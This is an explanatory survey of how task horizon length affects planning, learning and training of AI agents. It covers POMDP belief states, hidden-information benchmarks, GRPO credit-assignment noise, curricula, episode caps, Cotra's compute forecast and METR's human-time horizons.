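A robot stands at a locked safe with a four-digit code. Entering a code takes one action, and a note with the right code lies six steps away. An agent that knows the code can open the safe in one action. An agent that tries the 10,000 possible codes in turn needs about 5,000 actions on average. An agent that walks to the note, reads it on arrival, walks back and enters the code needs 6 + 6 + 1 = 13 actions.

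By the definition used so far, L is 1, because entering the correct code opens the safe in one action. That length is right for someone who already knows the code, but much too short for anyone else. Replaying a recorded run would not expose the problem, because entering the same code always has the same result.

The number of actions the agent needs depends on whether the code changes between episodes. If the code stays the same, a learner has to find it only once, and after that one action is enough. If the experimenter sets a new code and writes a new note for each episode, even a perfectly trained agent has to fetch the note every time.

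### Belief states

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP in which the agent sees an observation instead of the state, and the state determines the probability of each observation. Liu, Chung and colleagues (2022) point out in *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* that the best policy then generally depends on the whole history, not only on the latest observation. For example, the robot sees the same keypad before and after its trip to the note, but it should act differently the two times.

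A belief state summarises that history as a list of probabilities, one for each state the task might be in. After taking action a and observing o, the agent updates it with Bayes' rule:

new belief in s′ ∝ P(o | s′) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × (old belief in s)

The sum runs over all states s, and ∝ means that the agent rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The robot starts with a belief of 1/10,000 in each code. One wrong guess lowers its belief in the guessed code to 0 and raises its belief in each of the others to 1/9,999. Reading the note raises its belief in one code to 1. If a smudge means the last digit could be either a 1 or a 7, two codes get 1/2 each.

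The belief holds everything about the past that matters for the future, so a POMDP is also an MDP whose states are beliefs. In that MDP, walking to the note is progress because it changes the robot's belief, even though it does nothing to the safe. An information-gathering action is one that an agent takes only to learn something, and the shortest solution for someone who can see the code never includes one.

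### The best plan from what the agent knows

One repair is to measure the best plan that the agent could make from its own information. Such a plan branches on what the agent observes. Its worst-case depth is the number of actions on the longest branch, and its expected depth is the average over branches, weighted by the starting belief. The smallest expected depth, J, satisfies the same kind of equation as a shortest path with random outcomes:

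J(b) = the lowest value, over all actions, of (1 + expected J of the next belief)

J is 0 once the safe is open. The expected and worst-case depths are both 13 with a clear note, but rise to 13.5 and 14 with the smudged note.

The answer depends on what the agent knows at the start. Suppose the robot has already ruled out some of the codes:

| Codes still possible | Guessing, expected | Guessing, worst case | Fetching the note |
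|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5 | 10 | 13 |
| 20 | 10.5 | 20 | 13 |
| 100 | 50.5 | 100 | 13 |
| 10,000 | 5,000.5 | 10,000 | 13 |

With 20 codes left, guessing is better on average but fetching the note is better in the worst case, so the best plan also depends on the measure.

Even the figure of 13 is correct only if the robot knows where the note is. If the note is equally likely to be six steps to the left or six steps to the right, the robot needs 13 actions when it looks in the right place first and 25 when it doesn't, or 19 on average. Plan depth therefore depends on both the task and what the agent knows at the start, so an evaluator who reports it has to specify what the agent was told.

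### Why plan depth is expensive to compute

There are far more branching plans than action sequences. With two actions, there are 1,024 sequences of ten steps. If each action can lead to either of two observations, a ten-step plan needs one decision for the first step, two for the second, four for the third and so on. That makes 1,023 decisions and about 10^308 possible plans.

Good algorithms avoid listing them all, but probably no algorithm is fast on every problem. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) proves that finding the best policy is PSPACE-complete when the agent only partly observes the state. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, though possibly in exponential time. A fast algorithm for one PSPACE-complete problem would give fast algorithms for all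 of them, and few computer scientists expect one to exist. When the agent sees the full state, an algorithm can find the best policy in polynomial time.

*Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows that fast algorithms are also unlikely to guarantee even a policy within a constant factor, or a constant amount, of the best one. Finding the best policy among those with a short description is somewhat easier. According to *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies*, that problem is complete for NP^PP, a class that lies between NP and PSPACE but is still believed to be intractable.

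These results concern the worst case, and small problems like the safe can be solved by hand. For larger tasks, an evaluator can get an upper bound by asking someone to complete the task with only the agent's starting information. But a single run follows only one branch of a plan, so estimating the expected depth takes several runs with different hidden facts.

### Learning when the state is hidden

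The planning results assume that the agent knows the rules of the task, but a learner also has to discover them. In the ten-step lock with four actions, R-MAX needed at most 44 attempts when it could see how many correct actions it had entered, but it loses this advantage when that number is hidden.

Liu and colleagues restate an earlier result about a lock of this kind. At every step the lock is in either a "good" or a "bad" state. The right action keeps it good, any wrong action makes it bad for the rest of the episode, and the two states look identical until the end. The number of attempts any algorithm needs therefore grows exponentially with the episode's length. Two hidden states per step are enough for this, so the difficulty comes from what the learner can't observe, not from the size of the task.

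The lock is an extreme case because its observations carry no information. Liu and colleagues study "weakly revealing" tasks, whose observations carry at least a little. They define these tasks using a table with a column for each state and a row for each observation. Each entry is the probability of that observation in that state. A task is weakly revealing if the table's smallest singular value, a standard measure of how close its columns are to being redundant, is at least some α > 0.

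Suppose the lock has a light that is green 60% of the time in the good state and 40% of the time in the bad one. The smallest singular value is then 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. A light that behaved the same in both states would give 0, and a perfectly reliable one would give 1.

For tasks that meet the condition, Liu and colleagues prove that a learner can find a nearly optimal policy with a number of attempts that grows only polynomially with the episode length, 1/α, and the numbers of states, actions and observations. Their algorithm is optimistic, like R-MAX. It keeps every model of the task that fits the data almost as well as the best one, and picks the model whose best policy has the highest predicted reward. It follows that policy for an episode, then updates the set of models. Some dependence on α is unavoidable, because there are tasks with T steps per episode and A actions where any learner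 needs at least about the smaller of 1/(αT) and A^(T−1) attempts.

Sometimes a single observation doesn't reveal enough about the hidden facts, but m consecutive observations do. The guarantee still holds, but the number of samples needed grows polynomially with A^m, where A is the number of possible moves, and for some tasks no learner can manage with fewer than about A^(m−1). If the only clue lies six moves away, m is at least 7, and with four possible moves A^(m−1) is at least 4,096. The exponential growth therefore depends on how long the hidden facts take to show up, and the rest of the episode can be much longer without requiring many more samples.

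These results concern how much experience the algorithm needs, not how much computing time. The algorithm has to plan in a POMDP at every round, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it is computationally inefficient.

### Memory length and credit-assignment length

Suppose an agent must open a safe, and the code is written on a note somewhere else. After reading the note, the agent must remember the code on the way back. An agent that is still learning the task must also work out that walking away from the safe was a good idea. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) defines a separate length for each of these problems.

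A policy's memory length is the smallest n for which its choice of action depends only on the last n observations and the actions between them. The credit-assignment length is the smallest n for which the best action earns more reward over the next n steps than any other action, if the agent follows the policy afterwards. For a whole task, Ni and colleagues take the largest such n over the situations that an optimal policy encounters, and if several policies are optimal, they use the one with the smallest result.

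In the safe example, suppose the agent is rewarded only for opening the safe, and the episode ends after 13 actions. The memory length is 7, counting the observation at the note and the six on the way back. The credit-assignment length is 13, because the reward for the first step towards the note doesn't come until the last action.

Ni and colleagues separate the two lengths with a T-shaped maze. The agent walks down a long corridor and turns left or right at the end, where only one side has a reward. In the passive version, the agent starts at a clue that shows the correct side, and it is immediately given a small penalty for any delay in the corridor. In the active version, the clue is one step behind the starting point, and stepping back to see it brings no reward until the end of the episode.

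| Task (episodes of T steps) | Memory length | Credit-assignment length |
|---|---|---|
| Passive T-Maze | T | 1 |
| Active T-Maze | T | T |
| Umbrella Length, an older test of credit assignment | 1 | T |
| Simulated robots with hidden speeds | 2 | Short |

Ni and colleagues trained agents with either an LSTM, a neural network that reads its history one step at a time, or a transformer, the design behind today's language models. In the passive maze, transformers solved every length tested, up to 1,500 steps, while LSTMs began to fail at 250. In the active maze, both failed at 250. The transformers could clearly remember a clue for that long, and judging by their scores, they were reaching the end of the corridor, so Ni and colleagues attribute the failure to credit assignment. The problem may be circular, since stepping back to the clue doesn't help an agent that has not yet learned to use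 it.

Neither solution length nor plan depth would have predicted this failure. In the active maze with 250 steps, an agent that knows the correct side needs 248 actions, and an agent that doesn't know needs 250 with the best plan.

The evidence for this contrast is limited. The networks were small and learned from scratch, whereas a language model has been trained on text about notes and safes and may look for a clue without any training on the task. The transformers' advantage in memory was also much less clear in a task with images, where they did only slightly better than LSTMs and stayed close to the one-in-three success rate of guessing. The lengths are hard to obtain, too. Ni and colleagues estimated them by hand for existing benchmarks, and the computation needed to find their bound on memory length grows exponentially with T in the worst case.

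### What reference solutions leave out

The reference solution to a language-model agent's task is usually the informed one. The matplotlib bug takes about three actions for someone who knows which lines to change, but the agent starts with a bug report and can't see what a file contains until it opens it. An agent may also need to make a trial call to find out what format an undocumented service accepts, or ask which reading of an ambiguous instruction is intended. A reference solution omits these steps because its author had already taken them or never needed to. Similarly, in robotics, Wang and Li's solver knows the location of every hidden object.

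Hidden information can add little work. *Bellman Language Models* (Vatsa and Eiers, 2026) gives the example of a support agent whose customers can't send picture messages. In eight past cases, roaming was off in six, airplane mode was on in four, and four phones were limited to the old 2G network. Some phones had several faults. Checking and fixing either of the first two settings takes one turn of conversation, and the third takes two. A technician who could see the faults would need 6 × 1 + 4 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 18 turns for all eight customers. A technician who can't see them does best by running the checks in order of their chance of finding a fault per turn, highest first, which takes 21 turns. The other five orders take 22 to 30. Hidden information therefore adds a sixth to the work here, whereas it multiplied the work by 13 in the safe example.

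Real agents often do worse than the best available plan. Vatsa and Eiers found that Claude Opus 5.5 tended to ask about the most common fault only after asking about faults that never occur. In a simulated coding task, a solver chose well using a language model's own probability estimates, but the model chose worse when it made the decisions itself.

Agents also differ in how much they assume about what they haven't observed. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of planner. The first commits to a long plan based on guesses about what it can't see, and the second plans only over what it has observed. Both kinds were similarly accurate across three models. The second made fewer failed attempts but more calls to the model, so which looks more efficient depends on whether the evaluator counts actions or model calls.

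An agent can observe a fact and still fail to use it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, the log contained evidence against the mistaken belief before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A language model annotated the runs with the whole log in view, so some of this evidence may have been less obvious to the agents at the time. Still, many of these failures seem to come from agents not updating their beliefs rather than from missing observations.

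### Hiding information while the solution stays the same

Several benchmarks from 2026 remove information from a task without changing what counts as success. An agent that knew the missing facts could still use the original solution, so L stays the same and only the agent's information changes.

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, delete one or two pieces of an instruction, such as the location of a file or the meaning of "top customers". These are the results for 100 tasks from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, counting a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded:

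| Model | Full instructions | One piece missing | One missing, can ask | Two pieces missing | Two missing, can ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 60.5% | 73.7% | 38.7% | 80.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 50.0% | 71.1% | 43.5% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 44.7% | 68.4% | 40.3% | 77.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 44.7% | 76.3% | 35.5% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 52.6% | 63.2% | 38.7% | 66.1% |

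The way the tasks were selected exaggerates the falls in score. Pu and colleagues kept only tasks that Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 had each solved at least once with full instructions, which explains the three scores of 100%. They also chose half of the shortened versions because agents had failed every trial run on them. The recovery in scores when agents could question a simulated user is more informative, since it shows that the missing facts caused much of the loss.

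Agents can sometimes find those facts without asking. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of coding tasks, Sonnet 4.5 asked a question in only 11% of runs and solved 79% of the shortened tasks whether or not a user was available. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs, and its success rate rose from 69% without a user to 91% with one. Two agents given the same incomplete instructions can therefore need quite different numbers of actions to find the missing facts.

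In *AM-Bench* (2026), Huang, Li and colleagues made six incomplete versions of each of 48 tasks and ran five models in four harnesses, for 20,160 runs in total. Nobody answered the agents' questions. The last column shows the estimated results if every agent that asked a question had then done as well as it did with full instructions.

| What the agent was told | Success | Average tokens | Estimated success with answers |
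|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 76.5% | 106,900 | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.0% | 126,700 | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 12.5% | 119,500 | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 27.8% | 181,100 | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 19.4% | 166,000 | 29.1% |
| Rules ambiguous | 33.7% | 125,900 | 36.8% |
| Rules missing | 0.0% | 138,100 | 3.2% |

"Context" includes which data to use and how to submit the result. Agents without clear context used 55% to 69% more tokens, probably in part because they had to find and compare possible sources, which is work that a reference solution would not include.

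The other rows are harder to interpret. With the rules missing, agents finished the work about as often as before (77.5% versus 77.0%), but every finished run broke a rule that the instructions no longer mentioned. With the goal missing, an agent that sensibly stopped to ask counted as a failure. In some of these tasks, as with the safe after someone has removed the note, no plan can reliably succeed, so the low score doesn't measure the agent's skill. The five-minute time limit may also have cut off some agents that were still searching.

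A vague instruction can be worse than a missing one if it keeps an agent from noticing that it lacks information. Pu and colleagues observed that phrases such as "the file" often led agents to confident but wrong assumptions. In the *AM-Bench* results, a missing goal did more damage than an ambiguous one, but an ambiguous goal did more damage in the estimates for agents that get answers to their questions. Answers add an estimated 24.1 percentage points when the goal is missing and 6.6 when it is ambiguous. These estimates assume that any question, however poor, gets the agent all the missing information.

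To measure how much each hidden fact matters, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, use planning problems that a solver can handle exactly. In one of their 43 tasks, an agent plans rides for two vehicles, and the records don't show that vehicle 1 must return by 10:00. The value of learning a fact is

Δ = the lowest value, over all plans, of the larger of (loss if the fact is false, loss if it is true)

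Loss is the fraction by which a plan's cost exceeds the best possible cost, capped at 1. A plan that can't be carried out has a loss of 1. If one plan is best either way, Δ is 0 and the agent doesn't need to ask.

The return time has a Δ of 0.353 for an agent that knows only the records, but 0.007 for one that knows all the other hidden facts. For a 25-minute limit on rides, Δ instead rises from 0 for the first agent to 0.141 for the second. The value of a hidden fact therefore depends on what else the agent knows, and adding up the facts missing from an instruction is a poor way to measure how much harder the task has become.

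Tang and colleagues tested four models. When the models had all the facts, 5% to 28% of their first plans were impossible to carry out, compared with 58% to 98% when they had to ask for the facts. They uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of similar-sounding facts that didn't, so they were only slightly selective in what they asked. The test's rules made asking harder than it often is in real life, because the person with the answers responded only to questions about specific objects and not to general ones such as "Any other constraints?"

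How much work an agent must do to uncover a fact also depends on who has it. On 22 of the tasks, Tang and colleagues compared 19 human participants with a standard simulated user. After the agent submitted a wrong plan, the humans left out the fact needed to correct it in 43% of their replies, compared with 7% for the simulated user.

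## Training language-model agents on longer tasks

A pretrained language model starts with a much better policy than a learner that explores at random, but longer tasks still make its training less efficient. Fewer attempts succeed, it is harder to work out which actions helped, and each attempt takes more computation.

Many developers train agents with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a similar method. The model attempts the same task several times, and GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. It then makes every action in the above-average attempts more likely and every action in the below-average ones less likely. If all the attempts fail, their rewards all equal the average, and the model learns nothing from that task.

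Suppose a model picks the right action 90% of the time and a single mistake ruins an attempt. On a ten-step task, 35% of attempts succeed, and a group of 16 attempts almost always includes a success. On a 50-step task, only 0.5% succeed, and about 8% of groups include a success. The developer has to run nearly 13 times as many groups to get the same number of useful ones.

Training also often wastes attempts that nearly succeed. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) used GRPO to train a small model on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. Partial successes made up 39% to 47% of attempts throughout training but earned the same zero reward as complete failures.

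*Long-MDR* (Tai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly how much computation training on longer tasks takes. It trained an agent to research questions using web pages and images. Each training step used 512 attempts. Generating them took 14.8 minutes on average when the agent could take up to 25 turns. Later in training, when the limit was 50 or 75 turns, it took 25.3 minutes. Failed attempts used more tool calls on average than successful ones, so they took a disproportionate share of the computation.

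### Why credit gets noisier

An agent can take a correct early action in an attempt that fails because of a later mistake. GRPO then makes the correct action less likely. These errors average out over many attempts, but until then they add noise to training.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Actions*, presented at ICML in July, analyse where this noise comes from. Methods like GRPO multiply each action's update by the reward minus a baseline. The choice of baseline doesn't change the average update, but a good one reduces the noise. A nearly ideal baseline is the chance of success from the agent's current situation. GRPO instead uses the average success rate from the start of the task at every step. The extra variance from using the wrong baseline is

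(average squared size of the action's gradient) × (baseline used − best baseline)²

For example, suppose an agent's first search finds the right document half the time. The agent then succeeds 90% of the time if it has the document and 10% if it doesn't, so its success rate from the start is 50%. The table gives the average squared value of the reward minus the baseline, which determines how noisy the later updates are:

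| Result of the search | Best baseline (0.9 or 0.1) | GRPO's baseline (0.5) | No baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document found | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Document not found | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

GRPO's baseline makes the noise nearly three times as large as necessary, and after a failed search it is worse than no baseline. In a longer task, the chance of success has more opportunities to drift from its starting value. In a search experiment, Jiang and colleagues found that this gap could grow considerably as they raised the maximum number of turns. PPO trains a second network to estimate the chance of success at each step. It stayed stable in longer interactions where GRPO became unstable, but it learned more slowly because the second network needs training first.

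As successes become rare, the noise relative to the learning signal can grow exponentially with length. Jiang and colleagues write that the variance of the final reward can itself grow exponentially, but this can't be literally true for a reward of 0 or 1, whose variance never exceeds 1/4. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, likewise rejects any universal formula that predicts gradient variance from length alone.

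Results on ALFWorld are mixed. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) compares a method that gives each action its own credit with one that gives every action in a run the same credit. Separate credit did better by 0.4 percentage points in runs of up to five actions and by 5.6 points in runs of more than 20. But the comparison uses only one training seed. It also sorts runs by the number of actions taken, so the longer runs may come from harder tasks.

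*SERO* (2026) sorts tasks by the length of an expert's plan instead. In familiar settings, a trained agent completed about 90% of tasks with plans of up to five actions, 92% with six, and 90% with seven or more. In unfamiliar settings, the figures were 89%, 92% and 84%. Training can therefore remove most of the effect of length, at least over this narrow range.

### Starting with short tasks

A curriculum trains a model on easy tasks before hard ones. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) argue that a curriculum that moves from shorter to longer tasks can reduce the amount of training needed from exponential to polynomial.

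One training method builds long problems by chaining school mathematics questions, so that each answer supplies a number for the next question. In one chain, the model works out that a babysitter earned $10, uses that to find that a girl is $5 short of the price of a wallet, and then uses the 5 as the number of pages in each letter to calculate how many pages a man writes in a year. The model is rewarded only for the last answer, 1,040. It writes the whole solution in one response and uses no tools, so length here is measured in dependent questions rather than actions in an environment.

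Let q_j be the chance of answering question j correctly when all the earlier answers are correct. The chance of solving a chain of n questions is then

s_n = q_1 × q_2 × … × q_n

Motwani and colleagues show that the signal-to-noise ratio of a training update is proportional to the number of attempts times s_n. The number of attempts needed per update when training directly on long chains is therefore proportional to 1/s_n. If every q_j starts at 0.5, a chain of 20 questions has a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of success, so each update needs about a million attempts, ignoring constants. Even without noise, the improvement from each update shrinks exponentially with chain length.

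The curriculum starts with single questions and adds another only once the model answers the newest one correctly with probability at least 1 − ε. For the model to solve the full chain of n questions with probability c, ε must be about −ln(c)/n, which is about 1.1% for c = 0.8 and n = 20. When the model starts on a new question, it already gets through the earlier ones at least 80% of the time, so it is rewarded often. Each update needs the most attempts near the end of a stage, when the model rarely gets the newest question wrong and so has few mistakes to learn from. The number of attempts needed is then proportional to 1/ε, which is about 90 in this example. Because 1/ε grows in proportion to n, the total compute over all n stages is polynomial in n.

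This works because the agent can learn from partial progress before it can complete the whole task. Motwani and colleagues prove that rewarding each correct intermediate answer has a similar effect.

The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The model has one set of parameters for basic skill and a separate set for each position in the chain, so training on short chains can't change the skills that are specific to later positions.
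- It doesn't forget what it learned in earlier stages.
- It starts with a reasonable chance of getting each question right if the earlier answers are correct.
- Its gradients don't shrink too quickly as it masters a question.

The first assumption is false for real language models because they share parameters across positions, although sharing could help or hurt. Training this way also requires shorter versions of the task with answers that a program can check. These are easy to make for chained mathematics questions, but it is unclear what a shorter version of the matplotlib bug would be. The exponential scaling applies to a particular kind of training update, so it doesn't rule out a better method that learns directly from long chains.

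For the experiments, Motwani and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on chains of one to five questions, spending 200 training steps on each length. They gave three other training schemes the same amount of computation:

| Training | 1 question | 2 questions | 3 questions | 4 questions | 5 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 6.7% | 3.6% |
| Single questions only | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
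| Chains of five only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| All lengths mixed | 82.8% | 12.7% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Curriculum | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 18.8% | 9.8% |

The curriculum clearly did best on chains. Training on chains of up to three questions also raised success on chains of four from 6.7% to 15.6%, so the model had more successes to learn from in the next stage. The final model solved 2.2% of chains of eight, up from zero, though it had never trained on chains longer than five.

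Some of the gains carried over to other problems. Success on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics competition, rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, compared with 6.9% after ordinary training on single questions. Success on logic puzzles rose from 22.9% to 47.1%, while results on geometry problems fell slightly.

The experiments don't test the exponential and polynomial formulas, because chains of one to five questions are too short and the team did not measure how many attempts each length required. With mixed-length training, success on chains of two fell by almost two thirds. A shortage of rewards can't explain that drop, because two fifths of the training used chains of one or two questions, where rewards were common. Some other instability in training may have exaggerated the curriculum's advantage.

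Skill on short tasks does not always carry over to long ones. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), a small model learned four-step workflows by imitating correct examples, not by reinforcement learning. It then completed every four-step test task, but only 25% of the eight-step tasks and none of the 16-step ones. The longer workflows also gave the model more accumulated material to handle.

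The 2026 study *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* comes closer to isolating the number of required steps. According to labindex's *horizon length*, a short summary of the work, the study varied only the number of actions and kept the decision rules and reasoning the same. On longer versions, training became unstable and eventually collapsed. Macro actions, which combine several actions into one and so lower L, restored stability and greatly improved success. Models trained on short versions could also handle longer ones.

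This is good evidence that more steps can make training harder even when the individual decisions are no harder. It does not show how much of the effect comes from noisy credit assignment, because macro actions also shorten the record the model has to read.

### Changing the cap instead of the task

Other experiments keep the tasks the same and change the episode cap, T. Raising the cap allows longer attempts but does not lengthen the shortest solution.

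Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking vs. Doing*, trained agents on WebArena, a set of tasks on copies of real websites, with attempts capped at 5, 10 or 20 steps. They kept the successful attempts and trained the model to imitate them. The typical task takes about six steps, so a cap of five also removes many tasks from the training examples.

The agent with a cap of five steps learned quickly but then got worse, and it often stopped too early in tests that allowed 30 steps. The agent with a cap of 20 learned slowly and at first picked up habits such as clicking random links, because these had appeared in successful attempts. Higher caps helped most on sites that required exploration and made little difference on simpler ones.

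Shen and colleagues then raised the cap from 10 to 30 during training. On WebArena this beat the fixed cap of 20 by almost three percentage points, but with only 62 test tasks, that is a difference of about two tasks. A larger test on WebVoyager, with 427 tasks on live websites, is more convincing:

| Training cap | Success on WebVoyager |
|---|---|
| No training | 55.8% |
| Fixed at 10 | 59.1% |
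| Fixed at 30 | 45.2% |
| Raised from 10 to 30 | 64.8% |

With a fixed cap of 30 steps, the agent performed worse after training than before. The tasks were the same in every row, so the decline came from how the agent used the extra steps.

Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Elastic Horizon*, looked for the point where raising the cap stops helping. They call it the effective interaction frontier and write it as H*, a symbol that Wang, Bai and colleagues use for a different quantity, the shortest solution length. A task whose shortest solution is ten actions might need a cap of 30 for an agent that makes many wrong turns and a cap of 12 for a better one. The frontier can also rise as an agent improves and starts to solve longer tasks.

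Zhang and colleagues trained models with fixed caps from 10 to 80 on AppWorld, which simulates everyday phone apps, and BFCL, a test of calling software functions. With a seven-billion-parameter model, the best of eight attempts on AppWorld succeeded about 17% of the time at a cap of 10 and 60% at a cap of 30, then stayed level up to a cap of 60. On BFCL, the plateau ran from 20 to 50. Because both plateaus are wide, these results locate the frontier only roughly. The paper also describes a limit of 50 steps per attempt on both benchmarks. If that limit applied to these runs, caps above 50 would have had no effect.

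The method adjusts the cap on steps during training. It finds the length that 90% of recent successful attempts stayed within, adds ten steps to set a target, and moves the cap a tenth of the way towards that target. For example, if the cap is 15 and 90% of successes took 14 steps or fewer, the target is 24 and the next cap is 15.9. The extra ten steps matter because successful attempts can't be longer than the current cap, so they provide no information about tasks that need more steps.

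| Training cap | AppWorld, 7B model | BFCL, 7B model | AppWorld, 14B model | BFCL, 14B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 15 | 21.5% | 66.9% | 56.6% | 68.8% |
| Fixed at 50 | 31.1% | 60.4% | 65.8% | 64.1% |
| Raised in stages, 15 to 50 | 37.3% | 55.8% | 60.1% | 70.5% |
| Raised steadily, 10 to 50 | 36.2% | 69.1% | 67.5% | 70.2% |
| Adjusted to the agent | 39.5% | 71.6% | 77.9% | 73.6% |

The adaptive cap did best in all four comparisons. At one stage of training on AppWorld, it used 25% fewer tokens per training step than a fixed cap of 50. Raising the cap on a preset schedule, following Shen and colleagues, was less reliable. With the smaller model on BFCL, this schedule did worse than either fixed cap.

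Tai and colleagues raised their research agent's cap from 25 turns to 50 and then 75. The average number of tool calls rose only from 14.3 to 21.7, still below the first cap. Performance improved as the cap rose, but the evidence that the gradual schedule caused this is weak. A comparison run with a cap of 75 from the start did about as well at first and then declined, but it also imitated a stronger model throughout, whereas the main run stopped imitating it after five steps. Another run that imitated the stronger model for longer than the main run also declined, even with a cap of 25.

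*KLong* (2026) applies the same idea to a time limit, with training in stages that each allow more time.

A cap on steps can also distort results when no training takes place. In *Odysseys* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 perfectly completed 44.5% of a set of hard web tasks within 100 steps and 76.5% within 200. Many of its failures at the lower cap therefore came from running out of steps.

The amount of text a model can hold also limits how long its training tasks can be. In *LEXIHORIZON*, Nong, Wen and Liu (2026) raised this limit from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens for a search agent, and the share of attempts that ended in a valid answer rose from 67% to 99.9%. An attempt that runs out of room before answering gives the model no successful outcome to learn from, even if it was going well.

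### Horizon length in forecasts of training cost

Forecasters studied horizons for a different reason, to estimate how much computation training would take. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report made this estimate for an AI system capable of transforming the world, using the human brain as a guide to how large the model would need to be. The estimate also depended on what Cotra called the effective horizon length. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* quotes its definition as the average amount of data a model must process before it is clear, with a given confidence, whether a small change to the model improved performance.

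Cotra measured this amount in "subjective seconds", where one subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much experience as a person does in a second. In simplified form, the estimate was

training computation = (computation per subjective second) × (effective horizon length) × (number of learning signals needed)

A skill that gives a useful signal only once a day needs 86,400 times as much training as one that gives a signal every second, other things being equal. Cotra expected that doubling the horizon length would double the data required.

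Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, tested a related idea in a toy task. At each step, the model sees a handwritten digit and gets a reward of 1 for naming it correctly. The digits are unrelated, so each reward should count only towards the latest action. The researchers deliberately spread the credit over earlier actions by setting the discount factor to

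γ = 1 − 2/(h + 1)

for values of h from 1 to 256. When h = 1, γ is 0 and every action gets exactly the credit it deserves. When h = 256, γ is about 0.992, and each action also gets credit for many later rewards that it did nothing to earn.

Every unrelated reward adds some independent noise, and the variances of independent noise add up. Hilton and colleagues show that the variance of the gradient is therefore a fixed amount plus an amount that grows almost in proportion to h. Cancelling twice the variance takes twice the data, so the number of samples needed should be

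a + b × h

where a and b depend on the model and the target performance. The measurements for reaching 99% accuracy followed this line closely, although the fit was worse for short horizons and large models. Doubling h therefore less than doubles the cost at first, because part of the cost has nothing to do with the horizon.

The training required grows linearly in the digit task, rather than exponentially as with the combination lock and h1, because the digit task is a much easier problem. It gives a reward for every correct answer, and no action affects what comes next, so the model never has to search for a rare success. The experiment measures only how much extra training is needed when credit is noisy. An agent rewarded only at the end of a long task also has to find that reward.

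Laidlaw and colleagues' effective horizon, H, measures the cost of that search for a randomly exploring learner, and it enters the formula as an exponent:

| Measure | What it counts | Effect of doubling it on learning cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's effective horizon length | Subjective seconds of data per learning signal | Doubles the cost, by assumption |
| Hilton and colleagues' h | Steps over which the algorithm spreads credit | Less than doubles the cost, but close to it when h is large |
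| Laidlaw and colleagues' H | Lookahead a random explorer needs | Squares the factor A^H |

Hilton and colleagues also found that, to use computation efficiently, a model of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much training on a one-on-one version of the game Dota 2 as on the digit task with h = 1. They suggest that a longer horizon explains part of this difference, but the comparison can't confirm this because the two tasks differ in many other ways.

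*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* concludes that Cotra's idea is hard to use for quantitative predictions of how much computation training requires, though it may still offer qualitative insight. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that Cotra underestimated how fast the effective computation available for AI would grow, which is a separate part of the forecast.

Researchers have meanwhile become better at predicting how much computation larger training runs need. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) used small runs on two games, StarPilot and Craftax, to predict performance and the best training settings for runs with up to about 100 times as much computation. Such laws describe the effect of more training on the same game, so a developer can't use them to predict how much more training a longer version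 would take.

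## Human completion time as a scale of difficulty

For most of the work that people want AI agents to do, nobody knows the shortest solution length or the effective horizon, but the time a person takes is easy to measure. METR, a research non-profit, times skilled people on a set of tasks and runs AI agents on the same tasks. It then calculates each agent's 50% time horizon, which is the human completion time at which the agent's predicted success rate is 50%.

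Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the method in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They credit Richard Ngo with proposing human time as a yardstick for AI and cite Cotra's 2020 report for a similar idea.

### Choosing the tasks

METR takes its tasks from three sets. It enlarged the collection in January 2026, in what it calls version 1.1:

| Set | Human time | Tasks in the first paper | Tasks in version 1.1 |
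|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA: single decisions, such as completing a word of code | 1 to 30 seconds | 66 | 66 |
| HCAST: software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks | 1 minute to 30 hours | 97 | 157 |
| RE-Bench: machine learning research | 8 hours | 7 | 5 |

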